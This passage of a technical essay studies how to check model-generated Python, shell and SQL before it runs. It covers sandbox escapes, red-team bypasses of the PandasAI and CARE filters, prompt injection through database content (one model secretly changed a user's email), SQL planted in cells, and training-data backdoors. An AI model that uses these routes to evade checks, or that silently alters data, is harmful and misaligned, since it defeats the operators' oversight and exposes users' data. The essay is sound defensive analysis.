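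During the discussion, Serhiy Storchaka posted a short loop, made only of permitted operations, that crashed the interpreter. He said the underlying problem was old and had no adequate solution. A crash alone is not an escape, but Wilson observed that almost any crash gives an attacker a chance to take control.

Scripts can also do damage without a bug. One participant ran two ordinary-looking lines that extended a list without end, and his computer froze so badly that he had to hold down the power button. Ribbens had already acknowledged that his method couldn't prevent endless loops or stop scripts from using up memory. When another participant ran the same lines under an operating-system limit on memory, Python stopped almost at once with an ordinary error message.

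### Smaller subsets of Python

The participants agreed more about very small languages. Angelico thought an evaluator for numeric expressions would be useful and safe if it banned all attribute access. Stinner preferred to write the evaluator from scratch, because its author could also limit the size of the numbers. In plain Python, raising one number to a huge power can use up a machine's memory without calling any function. Anyone who wanted more than arithmetic had to add features back, and Angelico warned that each one added risk.

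In the 2013 discussion, Glenn Linderman had made the more ambitious suggestion that a restricted subset of Python with a validating compiler might still be a useful language, even if run-time checks made it slower. Coghlan replied later in the thread with the Python developers' standard advice to run the code in a separate process and confine that process with the operating system's facilities. In 2016 he still considered such sandboxes hard to use correctly, but much more reliable than those inside a language.

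RestrictedPython, from the web platform Zope, comes close to Linderman's suggestion. P.J. Eby's *Python jails* (2011) describes it as a specialised compiler on which the host can build its own guards and security policies. The compiler inserts calls to these guard functions at sensitive points. Where a script contains `order.amount_eur`, for example, the compiled program passes the object and the name to the host's guard, which either returns the value or denies access. The compiler can therefore reject some constructs itself and leave others to be checked at run time, when the name is available.

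The guards' protection depends on the policy they enforce, which the host must write for every kind of object it passes in. The Python Wiki's *Sandboxed Python* recommends RestrictedPython for untrusted code with a strictly defined job, such as small agents that may interact with other components in only a few ways. RestrictedPython's security record was unclear when the developers discussed it in 2016. Ribbens said that, as far as he could tell, nobody regarded the project as a failure. Stinner replied that nobody had seriously audited it. Both may have been right, since flaws can go unnoticed for years when few people look for them.

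Other designs either remove the dangerous operations from the interpreter or leave the language unchanged and intercept the program's input and output. PyPy, an alternative Python interpreter, takes the second approach, and its documentation refers readers to pysandbox to explain why PyPy does not restrict the language.

### The same failure in an analytics assistant

NVIDIA's red team, which attacks the company's own systems to find weaknesses, examined an internal tool built on PandasAI. Much like the order-management assistant, this open-source library takes a question in plain language, has a model write Python to answer it, and runs the code.

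PandasAI filtered generated code before running it. The red team got past the filter by calling functions in modules that the permitted libraries had imported. It also encoded forbidden names so that they appeared only when the code ran. In one demonstration, the generated code could reach the list of permitted attributes and added an entry to it. Schneider's requirement that a program be unable to alter its monitor also applies to a filter's data.

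The team tested the filter separately from the model by using a stand-in that always returned the same hostile code. This showed that the filter would fail against an adversarial generator. In another demonstration, the wording of a user's question led the model to return code that the attacker had prepared. An outsider could therefore combine these weaknesses to run commands on the server by asking a question about the data.

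Repairs took a long time. An outside researcher publicly reported a problem in April 2023, and NVIDIA reported more in June 2024. The maintainers released fixes three weeks later and confirmed in November that the fixes dealt with the original demonstration. Five days later, NVIDIA sent a new demonstration that still got through. The flaw received a public identifier, CVE-2024-12366, in February 2025. The maintainers have since added an extension that runs the code in a container and a check that uses a language model to assess whether the code is safe. NVIDIA considers the check open to bypass as well.

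NVIDIA concludes that containment is "the only scalable solution" and that filtering can only supplement it. The company has a commercial interest in this conclusion because it recommends its own agent toolkit for containment. One library's failure also doesn't show that every filter must fail. But the red team used the same kinds of routes that Python's developers had encountered years earlier, including a permitted library with unrestricted powers and names assembled at runtime. Anyone proposing a new filter for ordinary Python would need to explain how it closes those routes without rejecting the analyses that users ask for.

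### Shell commands

Coding agents, which edit and test software on a developer's computer, do much of their work through the shell, the program that interprets typed commands. A simple shell command looks far easier to check than a Python script:

```sh
grep -c Berlin customers.csv
make report
```

A parser splits each line into the name of a program and the words the shell will pass to it. The first line runs `grep` with an option, a search word and a file name. The second runs `make` with the word `report`. Neither line has classes or namespaces to follow.

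But the shell's grammar doesn't define what a command does. That depends on the program it runs. A checker's author can learn from the manual that `grep -c` counts the lines of a file that contain a word. What `make report` does depends on a file of instructions in the current directory, and the agent may have just written that file. The same command can build a harmless report in one directory and delete the source code in another. Even `grep` runs whichever program of that name the shell finds first.

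One precaution is to let the agent run commands on an allowlist without asking and require a person's approval for the rest. The allowlist must cover options as well as program names, because some options make a normally harmless program dangerous. For example, `find` normally lists files, but it has options that delete each file it finds or run another program on it. Each program parses its options by its own rules, so a reliable checker has to interpret every permitted command exactly as both the shell and the program will.

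Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code had a flaw, CVE-2025-66032, in which a safety check and the shell interpreted commands differently. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *CARE* that versions before 1.0.93 had a check meant to recognise read-only commands. A hostile command could get past it by changing how the shell separates words or by using abbreviated options. Exploiting the flaw reliably required untrusted content in the text the model was processing, as in a prompt injection.

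### CARE, a filter for shell commands

Liu and colleagues built CARE to check each shell command just before an agent runs it. Its static-first design uses fixed rules to decide most cases and a language model to decide only some of the unclear ones.

The first stage rewrites the command into a standard form. It removes wrappers, such as a shell called only to run another command, tidies up quotation marks and decodes some common disguises, all without running anything. The second stage parses the result and gives it four scores between 0 and 1:

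- The structure score rises if the command passes text to an interpreter or nests commands inside one another.
- The meaning score comes from a list of about 250 program names in nine risk classes. Reading programs score 0, the most destructive commands score 1, and a program that is not on the list scores 0.35.
- The path score depends on which files the command touches and whether it writes to them. Files that hold passwords or keys score high even if the command only reads them.
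- The pattern score comes from 139 rules for known attack techniques, most of them based on public catalogues.

CARE then computes

score = 0.3 × meaning + 0.3 × path + 0.3 × pattern + 0.1 × structure

and allows the command if the result is below 0.15. It denies the command at 0.35 or above, and marks anything in between as a warning. In the third stage, CARE denies a command with a warning if one piece of evidence is strong enough by itself, and sends the others to a language model with instructions to refuse when in doubt.

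In one example, harmless code copies a folder to another machine. It scores 0.40 for meaning, because it uses the network, and 0.75 for pattern, because it matches a rule about transfers between machines. The total is 0.3 × 0.40 + 0.3 × 0.75 = 0.345, just below the threshold for denial. The language model classifies the code as a routine transfer and allows it.

Under this formula, a command that runs a program CARE has no entry for scores 0.3 × 0.35 = 0.105 if nothing else about it looks suspicious, and CARE allows it. CARE therefore behaves like a denylist for unfamiliar programs. Lowering the first threshold from 0.15 to 0.10 would stop these commands. When Liu and colleagues tested this on their main set of 220 dangerous and 329 safe commands, detection rose from 75.9% to 96.8%, but the share of safe commands blocked rose from 1.8% to 23.1%. The lower threshold catches about 46 more dangerous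 commands and blocks about 70 more safe ones, so scores between 0.10 and 0.15 do not separate the two groups.

At the normal threshold, CARE missed 53 of the 220 dangerous commands. The static rules blocked six of the 329 safe ones, and the language model correctly released three of those. The rules alone took an average of 0.34 milliseconds per command, and the full system took 2.32. The dangerous commands came mostly from two public collections of attack tests, and the safe ones mostly from a collection of everyday commands.

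CARE barely affected ordinary work. In a test of 300 everyday tasks, an unguarded agent solved 57.3%, and an agent with CARE, which refused only once, solved 57.0%. IBM's safety model Granite Guardian detected 82.3% of the dangerous commands in the main test, more than CARE did, but it also blocked 45.9% of the safe ones. On the everyday tasks, it cut the success rate to 36.7%.

False positives were more common on less familiar material. In three further tests, the full version of CARE blocked 8% to 13% of safe commands. The test pool deliberately included harmless commands that look dangerous, such as one that deletes temporary files, so the rate may be lower in normal use.

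Liu and colleagues also measured harm by prompting a language model with attack goals and running 600 of the commands it wrote in a container. Without any guard, 74.8% of the commands ran successfully. With only 22 keyword rules, 72.7% did, and with only CARE's static rules, 37.3% did. The full CARE system let the figure rise to 52.5% because its language model released commands that the static rules had flagged. The same model had written the attacks, and Liu and colleagues suspect that this made it too lenient in judging them. A host that uses one model to both generate and review code may have the same problem.

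The 600 commands were the same for every guard, and the generator could not adapt to CARE. An adversarial generator could revise a command after each refusal. Even without revising, five independent draws from the dangerous commands in the main test would give it about a 75% chance of getting at least one past CARE.

CARE also checks each command separately. An agent can download a file, make it executable and run it in three steps, each of which may look acceptable alone. Liu and colleagues say such sequences are outside CARE's scope, and that the system only partly reduces risk and should be used with a sandbox.

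### Catching mistakes

Filters work better on code that is written to comply with the policy. Such code has no need to assemble a forbidden name from pieces or hide a deletion inside another command. Any dangerous operation included by mistake usually appears plainly in the text, where a filter can find it in less than a millisecond. For the order-management assistant, a filter might reject any script that opens a network connection or writes a file, since answering questions about last month's orders requires neither.

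False alarms matter even here, because dangerous commands are rare in normal work. In an example from Liu and colleagues, 100 of 10,000 commands are dangerous. CARE would block about 76 of those and about 90 safe ones, so more than half of its refusals would be wrong. A developer who sees that many false alarms may start approving commands without reading them.

It is also uncertain how many honest mistakes CARE would catch. Its dangerous test commands came from attack collections and prompts with attack goals, and a careless agent's errors may look different. The most common error might be an ordinary delete command, on CARE's list and correctly formed, that names the wrong folder in the agent's own workspace. CARE gives paths in the workspace a score of 0.

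## What makes a database query checkable before it runs?

The order-management assistant's SQL query names every table, column and function it uses, so a checker can apply most of the policy before the query runs. Python and shell code may not name everything they use.

Programmers used to have a simpler defence, which was to write each query once, with gaps for the user's input. The database treated whatever filled a gap as a plain value, so a customer's name typed into a form couldn't change what the query did. This defence doesn't work when a model writes the whole query afresh for every question, because no part of the query is fixed. sql-guardrail, an open-source Python library, addresses this problem by checking the SQL that the model writes.

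### One query, six stages

Besides the query, the checker needs the policy's allowlist and the database's catalogue, which records the tables, columns and functions that exist. It starts with a closed grammar, a complete list of the forms a query may take. A small one could look like this, with optional parts in square brackets:

```
query      = SELECT values FROM table [joins] WHERE condition
             [GROUP BY columns] [HAVING condition] [LIMIT number]
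join       = JOIN table ON column = column
condition  = value comparison value
           | condition AND condition
           | condition OR condition
value      = column | number | text | function(value)
```

This grammar has no rule for `DELETE`, `UPDATE` or `DROP`, so the parser can't build a tree for any of them, and the checker doesn't need a separate rule to ban them. The example query fits the grammar, and parsing it gives the tree from the first section. The checker then uses the catalogue to work out which table each column belongs to, so it treats `c.name` as `customers.name` and `o.amount_eur` as `orders.amount_eur`.

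For each stage of the check, the table gives a different query that fails there.

| Stage | Rejected query | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Parse with the closed grammar | `SELECT name FROM customers WHERE tenant_id = 7 FOR UPDATE` | The grammar has no rule for `FOR UPDATE`, which locks rows |
| Require a single `SELECT` | `SELECT name FROM customers WHERE tenant_id = 7; DELETE FROM orders` | More text follows the end of the first query |
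| Look up tables and columns | `SELECT amount FROM salaries WHERE tenant_id = 7` | `salaries` is not on the allowlist |
| Look up functions | `SELECT SLEEP(60) FROM customers WHERE tenant_id = 7` | `SLEEP` is not on the allowlist |
| Require the tenant condition | `SELECT name FROM customers WHERE tenant_id = 7 OR id > 0` | `OR` makes the tenant condition optional |
| Cap joins and rows | `SELECT name FROM customers WHERE tenant_id = 7 LIMIT 1000000` | The limit exceeds the host's maximum |

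At the second stage, the checker must confirm that the query extends to the end of the text, because a parser that stopped at the end of the first complete query would miss the deletion. At the third stage, it must check the table's real name against the allowlist and ignore any alias. Otherwise a query could alias `salaries` as `customers` and pass.

The tenant stage relies on the fact that a row satisfies "T AND R" only if it satisfies T. If the tenant condition is one of the parts that `AND` joins at the top level of the `WHERE` clause, every row in the answer must meet it, whatever the other parts are. The checker needs to find such a condition for each use of a table, since a query can use `customers` twice under two names.

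The example query passes the first five stages but has no row limit, so at the last stage the host must either refuse it or add a limit.

### What the grammar leaves out

The previous section's currency script built a column name from a setting and passed it to `getattr`. SQL's core language has no way to do this. A query can join the strings `'internal_'` and `'margin'`, but the result is text, not a reference to the column `internal_margin`. A query that chooses between currencies has to list the candidate columns, for example with a `CASE` expression that names `amount_eur` and `amount_usd`. The checker can look up both, even though it can't determine which one a particular employee will get.

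Core SQL also has no equivalent of Python's `eval`. Many databases add one, as either a statement or a function that runs text as a query. The closed grammar excludes the statement, and the allowlist excludes the function.

A query in this grammar always finishes, because it has no loops that could run forever. In the worst case, the database goes through every combination of rows from the tables that the query names. With 10,000 customers and a million orders, that makes 10 billion combinations, which is slow but finite. The halting proof depends on programs that may never finish, so it doesn't apply here. (SQL's recursive queries can run forever, and the grammar has no rule for them.)

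These three properties hold only for the part of SQL that the grammar covers, so the checker must refuse everything else. This also helps when a database upgrade adds a new kind of statement, which stays forbidden until someone adds it to the grammar. By contrast, new-style classes in Python 2.2 opened ways out of `rexec`. A database upgrade could still change what a permitted function does.

### How HeimdaLLM checks a query

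HeimdaLLM, another open-source Python library, applies similar stages to queries for SQLite, MySQL and Postgres. Its main example is a film-rental database, where a customer asks how much they have spent each month. The generated query joins three tables, adds up the payments and requires `customer.customer_id = :customer_id`. The host fills the `:customer_id` placeholder with the logged-in customer's number, so the generator never chooses whose records to return.

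HeimdaLLM checks queries with a grammar and a validator. The grammar accepts only `SELECT` queries and excludes those that store their result in a new table or lock rows. The validator is a short Python class in which the host sets the rules for its own database. The validator in HeimdaLLM's *Validation only* permits two specific joins, allows at most ten rows and requires a condition on the customer's number.

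A query can leak a column's values without returning them. Suppose the assistant may not show `internal_margin` but may use it in a condition. It could test whether one order's margin is above 50%, then above 25% or 75%, and so on. Each answer halves the range, so ten queries would locate the margin to within a tenth of a percentage point. HeimdaLLM's *SQL*, a guide to attacks and defences, therefore treats any column used in a condition, join, grouping or sort order as a possible leak. The library finds these columns however deeply the query nests them and, by default, allows only those that the query may return.

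HeimdaLLM also refuses `SELECT *`, which returns every column of a table, but it permits `COUNT(*)`, which only counts rows.

To check the required condition, the library walks down from the top of the `WHERE` clause and stops on any branch where it meets an `OR`. It would refuse this harmless condition:

```sql
(c.tenant_id = 7 AND o.amount_eur > 1000)
OR (c.tenant_id = 7 AND o.amount_eur < 10)
```

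Both halves require tenant 7, but the query is refused because neither tenant condition connects to the top through `AND` alone. The generator can fix this in one more attempt by writing `c.tenant_id = 7` once and putting the two amount conditions in brackets after it.

HeimdaLLM repairs other problems itself. According to its *SQL Reconstruction*, it edits the parse tree to add a missing row limit, lower an excessive one, or drop forbidden columns from the output, then checks the edited query. It doesn't remove forbidden columns from conditions, which is sensible because deleting a condition could add rows to the answer. Editing can also break a query. In one documented repair, the library adds a table's full name to a column after the query has given that table a short name. Databases generally reject that combination, which is safe but leaves the user without an answer.

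### The problem with outer joins

The running query uses an inner join, which returns only orders and customers that match. An outer join also returns rows from one table that have no match in the other. HeimdaLLM's grammar excludes outer joins, because they can make a tenant condition ineffective even when it is present and joined by `AND`:

```sql
SELECT o.id, o.amount_eur
FROM customers AS c
RIGHT JOIN orders AS o
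  ON o.customer_id = c.id AND c.tenant_id = 7 AND o.tenant_id = 7;
```

Here the conditions only determine which orders have a matching customer. `RIGHT JOIN` keeps every order, with or without a match, so the query returns the orders of all tenants.

Banning outer joins rules out some ordinary questions, such as what each customer spent last month, including customers who ordered nothing. An inner join would drop those customers. A safe query for this question does exist:

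```sql
FROM customers AS c
LEFT JOIN orders AS o ON o.customer_id = c.id AND o.tenant_id = 7
WHERE c.tenant_id = 7
```

`LEFT JOIN` keeps unmatched customers but not unmatched orders. The `WHERE` clause restricts the customers to tenant 7, and the join condition restricts the orders. To accept this query and refuse the previous one, a checker would have to work out which table each condition filters. sql-guardrail counts a tenant condition only if it is in the `WHERE` clause or in the condition of an inner join, so it would refuse both. Moving `o.tenant_id = 7` to the `WHERE` clause would satisfy the rule but drop customers without orders, because their order columns are blank.

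A tool can limit which rows a query reads by rewriting the query before it runs. SLayer's *Row-Level Security (Forced Column Filter)* describes replacing each table in a query with a subquery that selects only the tenant's rows, so both inner and outer joins use only those rows. If SLayer can't confirm whether a table has the column that identifies the tenant, it blocks the query.

### sql-guardrail's design

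sql-guardrail never changes a query. The host writes a policy file that lists tables, columns and required conditions, and the library returns a verdict with its reasons. The host must then run exactly the text that it submitted. If it strips comments or tidies the query afterwards, it has to check the new version too.

sql-guardrail's tenant rule is stricter than the one in HeimdaLLM's film-rental example. That example places a condition only on the customer table and relies on a join to select the right payments. The same approach would work for the order-management query if every order belonged to the same tenant as its customer, but a single wrong record could expose another tenant's data. sql-guardrail doesn't depend on consistent records because it requires a condition for every use of each protected table.

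It also limits the number of joins, the depth of nesting, the number of rows, and the size of both the query and its tree. Its function allowlist is optional. Leaving that choice to the host is dangerous because one of the functions the list is meant to block can read files on the database server.

Another of its checks flags conditions that are always true, such as `1=1` or `id = id`. According to the library's documentation, it misses `id*0=0`. Like the filters on Python code, this check searches for known bad patterns, and a different expression can have the same effect. The tenant rule is more reliable because it checks that a required condition is in the right place, so adding `AND id*0=0` to a query with a proper tenant condition changes nothing.

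Neither library offers strong evidence that its implementation is sound. Until an independent security audit is complete, HeimdaLLM's developer advises against using it in production without a careful risk assessment. sql-guardrail has more than 500 tests, sorted by type of attack, but tests cover only the attacks someone has anticipated.

HeimdaLLM and sql-guardrail also give different advice about the database's own controls. HeimdaLLM's *Safely executing LLM-generated SQL* rates several methods individually. A read-only database user can't change anything but can read every tenant's rows. Row-level security, a set of rules the database uses to filter rows, hides other tenants' data but doesn't stop commands that alter tables. HeimdaLLM favours static checking and separate copies of the database for each user, on the grounds that either could in principle solve the whole problem. But a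 read-only user combined with row-level security covers both gaps. sql-guardrail recommends this combination behind its own check, along with a time limit on queries. This advice is safer because the database applies these controls as it executes the query and doesn't depend on another program's parser. HeimdaLLM acknowledges that its own grammar may have undiscovered holes because SQL is so complex.

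### What a query touches and what it means

The checker can find every table and column that a query might read by walking through its tree once. It doesn't need to know what rows the database contains, because a query that uses only `customers` and `orders` can't read `salaries` in any database. (If a name refers to a view, which is a stored query, the catalogue shows which tables lie behind it.)

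Determining what a query means is much harder. Two queries are equivalent if they return the same rows on every possible database, and no algorithm can decide this for all queries. The proof uses first-order logic, where sentences such as "Every order has a customer" combine statements about tables with "and", "or", "not", "for every" and "there is". Trakhtenbrot's theorem states that no algorithm can decide, for every sentence, whether some finite database makes it true. This holds if the sentences can refer to a table with at least two columns (University of Washington, *Finite Model Theory Lecture 15*, 2025), but the question is decidable if every table has just one column.

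Trakhtenbrot's theorem follows from the undecidability of the halting problem. A logical sentence can describe a table of a machine's steps from start to finish, and a finite table of this kind exists exactly when the machine halts. *Trakhtenbrot's Theorem in Coq* (Kirst and Larchey-Wendling, 2021) develops the theory in a proof assistant, a program that checks each step of a proof.

Trakhtenbrot's theorem implies that no algorithm can always decide whether two queries are equivalent. For any sentence S, let Q be a query that returns one row if S is true and nothing otherwise, and let E be a query that never returns anything. Q and E are equivalent exactly when no finite database makes S true, so an algorithm for equivalence would also decide whether some finite database makes S true, which Trakhtenbrot proved undecidable. *Principles of scalable data management* (Gatterbauer) gives this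 result for relational calculus, the logical language on which SQL's core is based. *Exercise Sheet 6* (Marx and Krötzsch, 2023) asks students to prove in the same way that no algorithm can always decide whether a query ever returns anything.

Checking a query before it runs is difficult because the check must consider every possible database. Evaluating a first-order query on one given database is always possible. Krötzsch (2016), in *Database Theory*, classifies that task as PSPACE-complete, so it may take a long time but needs only memory polynomial in the size of the input.

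The same argument shows why a checker shouldn't try to determine exactly which data a query reads. Suppose a query asks for the amounts in `salaries`, but only if some condition S holds for other tables. No algorithm can determine for every S whether such a query ever returns a salary. The checker rejects the query anyway because it names `salaries`, a table that isn't needed to answer a question about orders.

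Equivalence is decidable for simpler queries, such as conjunctive queries, which can only join tables and require values to be equal, with `AND` between the conditions. Two queries are equivalent if each is contained in the other, and one query is contained in another if, on every database, the other also returns every row it returns. Chandra and Merlin proved in 1977 that deciding containment for conjunctive queries is NP-complete. A proposed proof of containment can be checked quickly, but no known method finds one quickly in every case.

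Consider two questions about customers:

- A asks who placed an order on 1 September worth exactly 50 euros.
- B asks who placed an order on 1 September and also placed an order worth exactly 50 euros.

Query A is contained in query B because A's single order can serve as both of the orders in B. B is not contained in A, because B's two orders may be different and neither has to meet both requirements. The general method is to look for a way to match every table reference in B to one in A so that all of B's conditions still hold. If A has n references to the same table and B has m, there are up to n^m matchings to try, which is 1 in this example but 10 billion if both queries have ten references. Chandra and Merlin's result applies to answers that are sets of rows, whereas SQL normally keeps duplicates.

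A host could use containment to enforce a policy such as "return only rows that this approved query would return", but the four clauses of the order-management policy don't require containment.

### Datalog

Datalog, a query language made of logical rules, shows that guaranteed termination doesn't make equivalence decidable. These two rules define membership of a group, including membership through other groups:

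```
member(X, G) :- direct(X, G).
member(X, G) :- direct(X, H), member(H, G).
```

The first rule makes X a member of G if the database lists X directly under G. The second rule makes X a member of G if the database lists X under some H that is also a member of G. The second rule refers to itself, so it can apply repeatedly, but pure Datalog can't create new values. A database with 1,000 names allows at most a million possible pairs, so the computation must eventually run out of new pairs and stop.

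*Cedar* (Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues, 2024) cites a 1993 proof by Shmueli that equivalence of Datalog programs is undecidable. Rego, a popular language for access rules, builds on Datalog. A program can evaluate a Rego policy for one request, but a tool that compares any two policies over all requests would be difficult to build.

### Cedar

Cedar, a policy language from Amazon Web Services, has tighter limits. An application asks Cedar whether a particular user may perform a particular action on a particular item. A policy for the order-management system could read:

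```
permit (
  principal,
  action == Action::"ReadOrder",
  resource
)
when { principal.tenant == resource.tenant };
```

The principal is the user and the resource is the order. Cedar denies a request unless some policy permits it, and a policy that forbids the request overrides any that permit it.

Cedar policies can't change data, run general loops or define recursive rules. They use a built-in test to check whether an item belongs to a group, directly or through other groups. They can multiply numbers only by constants and match text only against simple patterns. These restrictions let Amazon's engineers translate every policy that passes Cedar's type checker into a formula for an SMT solver, a program that searches for values that make a formula true.

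Cedar's tool compares two sets of policies by using a solver to search for a request, together with data about users and resources, that one set allows and the other denies. If no such case exists, the sets are equivalent. Otherwise the solver returns an example. Cutler and colleagues illustrate this with a task-list application. One policy lets all users create lists and see which lists they own, and another forbids interns from creating lists. Someone replaces the two with a single policy that excludes interns from both actions. The solver then finds an intern who can no longer see which lists they own.

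In Cedar, a team of users can't contain itself, even indirectly, so team A can't be inside team B while B is inside A. A solver without this rule might return such a case as a false alarm. Stating the rule for all teams requires a "for every" statement, which makes the problem undecidable again. But a policy can refer to only finitely many items, so the tool adds the rule only for those, such as teams A and B in a policy about the two.

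Cedar's comparison is therefore both sound and complete. AWS explains that completeness means no false positives, so if the tool reports a violation, at least one scenario produces it. No checker can be both sound and complete for arbitrary programs, but Cedar's can be for Cedar policies because they can't express every program. The SQL checkers are at best sound, since they refuse some harmless queries.

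Cutler and colleagues timed the analysis on three example applications. They split each policy that covered several actions into separate policies, then checked whether the result was equivalent. Translating and solving took 75.1 milliseconds on average. Cedar also decided individual requests 43 to 81 times faster than Rego in their tests, though most of the team worked for Amazon, which developed Cedar. Rego was slower partly because its policies had to work out indirect group membership, which Cedar does itself.

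*SymCert* (Torlak, 2026) reports more recent results from running a demonstration tool on eight published example applications. The tool checks whether any policy allows or denies every request, whether one policy covers every request that another covers, and whether two policies are equivalent. Each question took less than 20 milliseconds to translate and less than 40 to solve. These times aren't directly comparable with the 2024 figure, because the questions and the computer were different. The tool found possible mistakes, such as redundant policies, in three of the eight applications.

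Torlak also proved the translation correct for the whole language in Lean, a proof assistant. An earlier proof, done on paper, covered only a subset. The Lean proof runs to 21,747 lines for a 2,239-line model, and it exposed subtle bugs during development. The solver and the production version of the tool must still be trusted without proof. Amazon's developers wrote the production version in another language and test it every day against the proved one.

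Checking Cedar policies in advance is especially important because, according to *How We Built Cedar* (2024), Cedar ignores any policy that causes an error while it evaluates a request. Cedar could therefore allow a request that a faulty prohibition should have stopped. The type checker rules out most such errors before anyone uses the policy.

For the order-management assistant, the host could combine the two kinds of check. The SQL checker would list the tables and columns in a query, and Cedar would check whether the employee may read each one. Before deploying the policies, the company could use the solver to check whether any of them ever lets an intern read `salaries`.

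*AutoCedar* (2026) uses Cedar's type checker and its translation of policies into formulas to help a language model write policies. When a policy fails a check, the system returns the failure to the model, with a counterexample if there is one, and keeps the goal fixed. In 200 test cases, the final policy agreed with a reference policy on every possible request 89% of the time, compared with 66% when the same model wrote policies directly. A solver can prove this equivalence for Cedar policies, but no general method can do so for SQL queries or Datalog programs.

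## Where do query checks fail when the query's author is adversarial?

Checking a query's parse tree protects the host only if the database does what the tree describes. The database rarely does something else when the query's author is honest, but an adversarial author looks for queries that make it do so, and for queries that do harm even when the checker interprets them correctly.

### How a model comes to write hostile SQL

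In an ordinary SQL injection, an attacker types text into a form, the application pastes it into a query, and the database runs part of it as SQL. In *From Prompt Injections to SQL Injection Attacks*, Pedro, Carreira and colleagues (2023) studied a newer route, in which the attacker gets a language model to write the hostile query. They built a small job-advertising site with a chatbot based on GPT-3.5, gave the chatbot full rights over the database, and ran seven attacks 30 times each.

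With its standard prompt, the chatbot deleted a table or listed every user's details for anyone who asked. The team then added instructions to write only `SELECT` queries and return only the current user's data. These stopped crude requests, but slightly more elaborate ones succeeded every time. Two other attacks reached the model through the database. In one, the attacker put instructions in a job description. When another user asked about the available jobs, the model read the description, changed an email address in the table of users, and answered the question without mentioning the change. GPT-4 resisted this attack but not the others.

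Those models are obsolete, but the weakness has persisted. In *Data Agents Under Attack*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested assistants that answer questions by running SQL and Python. One test used 25 variants of an attack that plants SQL in table cells and column comments, and counted any unauthorised effect as a success. With the same open-source assistant running each model, 48% of variants succeeded on GPT-5.2, 44% on Claude Sonnet 4.6, and 24% each on Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2. On Google's BigQuery service 24% succeeded, and on Databricks none did. One variant is worth four percentage points, so the small differences mean little, and newer models have since replaced all four.

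An attacker can also compromise a model before anyone uses it by altering its training data. Atlas' survey *Query Validation and Safety Gates for Text-to-SQL Pipelines* cites an experiment that altered 0.44% of a model's training data. The model then wrote a prepared malicious query about 79% of the time when a question contained a hidden trigger, and behaved normally otherwise.

*Please Don't Kill My Vibe* (2025) explains that prompt injection is harder to prevent than SQL injection because SQL has exact rules for separating text from commands, while a language model has no comparable rule for separating instructions from data. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian (2026), in *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation*, add that the model usually carries the attacker's influence to a component that trusts its output, rather than creating the vulnerability itself. The defence therefore belongs between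 the model and the database, or in the database itself.

### Two readings of one query

Suppose a generator writes this:

```sql
SELECT "internal_margin" FROM orders WHERE tenant_id = 7;
```

In MySQL's default setting, double quotes enclose text, so `SELECT "internal_margin" FROM orders` returns the words "internal_margin" once for each order. In PostgreSQL, they enclose a name, so the same query returns the margins. If the host runs PostgreSQL but the checker follows MySQL's rule, the checker treats the column name as harmless text and accepts a query that reads a forbidden column.

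SQL has a published standard, but every database has its own dialect. *Detecting DBMS Bugs with Context-Sensitive Instantiation and Multi-Plan Execution* (2023) notes that PostgreSQL may reject a statement that SQLite runs, and that some databases apply syntax checks that their grammar files don't contain. A checker that copies a database's grammar may therefore still not match the database's behavior. The parser in SQLGlot, a Python library that many SQL tools use, supports several dialects and has more than 20,000 lines of code. *Dialect-Agnostic SQL Parsing via LLM-Based Segmentation* (2026) reports that adding a dialect often takes over 1,000 more. If a checker uses this parser, all of that code becomes part of the checker's trusted base.

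Comments can also cause checks to miss queries. Most parsers skip comments, but MySQL runs the contents of those that start with a special marker, so that developers can include MySQL-only instructions in portable code. *Spinner* (2021) tested one SQL parser for Python and one for JavaScript, and neither recognised queries inside such comments.

### Connectors that checked too little

Agents often reach a database through a connector, a small program that passes the agent's queries to the database. Many connectors follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for linking models to outside tools.

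Datadog Security Labs' *MCP vulnerability case study* (2025) describes a flaw in Anthropic's reference connector for PostgreSQL. The connector ran each query, without checking it, inside a read-only transaction, a group of statements in which the database refuses writes. But it accepted several statements in one string, so the first could close the transaction and the next could delete every table.

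A researcher reported the flaw eight days after the connector's release in November 2024, and Datadog reported it independently in April 2025. Anthropic fixed the source code in May and archived the project, but the packaged version stayed unpatched, and in August people were still downloading it about 21,000 times a week. Datadog's fix sends each query as a prepared statement, which PostgreSQL limits to a single statement.

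*SQL Query Engine* (2026) describes a pipeline that relies on a read-only setting in its database driver, which the paper calls a "hard boundary". The boundary holds only if a query can't close the transaction or change the setting, and a developer needs to test this for each driver.

Other connectors checked only how a query began. OSV's *CVE-2025-59333*, an entry in a public catalogue of software flaws, describes one that accepted any string starting with `SELECT`, even if more statements followed. *DRL* (2026), a design for business databases, accepts statements that start with `SELECT` or `WITH`. In PostgreSQL, a statement that starts with `WITH` can delete rows, so this test alone doesn't guarantee that a query is read-only.

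In research presented in 2026, the security company Akamai used an automated tool to review about 300 official MCP connectors and reported flaws in three. The connector for Apache Pinot, an analytics database, checked only that a query began with `SELECT`, so it allowed queries on any table. It also let anyone who could reach it over the network use it without logging in. The connector for Apache Doris, another analytics database, had a more elaborate validator, but this checked only the first part of a query. The connector also took the database's name in a separate field and put the contents in front of the query without checking them, so SQL in that field reached the database.

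*CVE-2025-66335* (Chen, 2026), Apache's notice of this flaw, covers versions before 0.6.1. Two months later, Kirs (2026) announced a second flaw, *CVE-2025-66336*, in the same versions. Another part of the connector inserted an unchecked database name into a query for table descriptions and ran the query without applying the caller's permissions. A checker has to examine the complete string that the database will receive, whatever route it takes.

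Akamai's three cases don't show how common such flaws are, since an automated review can miss some. Draxlr's *MCP Servers for SQL*, a vendor's guide, reports that an independent researcher, Maximilian Hildebrand, found ways around read-only mode in 14 SQL connectors.

### Rebuilding the query

A host can avoid most of these disagreements by converting the tree that the checker accepted back into SQL and running that SQL instead of the generator's text. This removes comments and any second statement that the parser skipped, because the tree contains neither.

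In the `internal_margin` example, the mistaken checker has a piece of text in its tree, so a printer for PostgreSQL puts it in single quotes:

```sql
SELECT 'internal_margin' FROM orders WHERE tenant_id = 7;
```

PostgreSQL now returns the words instead of the margins. The checker still misreads the query, but the employee gets a useless answer rather than forbidden data.

The printer becomes part of the trusted base. It has to write every name and text value so that the database can parse it in only one way. If it mishandles a quotation mark inside a customer's name, the checker and the database can again parse the query differently. sql-guardrail never rebuilds a query, so it still depends on the two parsers agreeing.

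The checker can also use the database's own parser. Atlas lists pg_query, a library that extracts PostgreSQL's parser and produces the same parse trees. This removes most dialect differences if the versions match, but the checker must then handle PostgreSQL's full grammar and should reject most of it.

### When a SELECT does more than read

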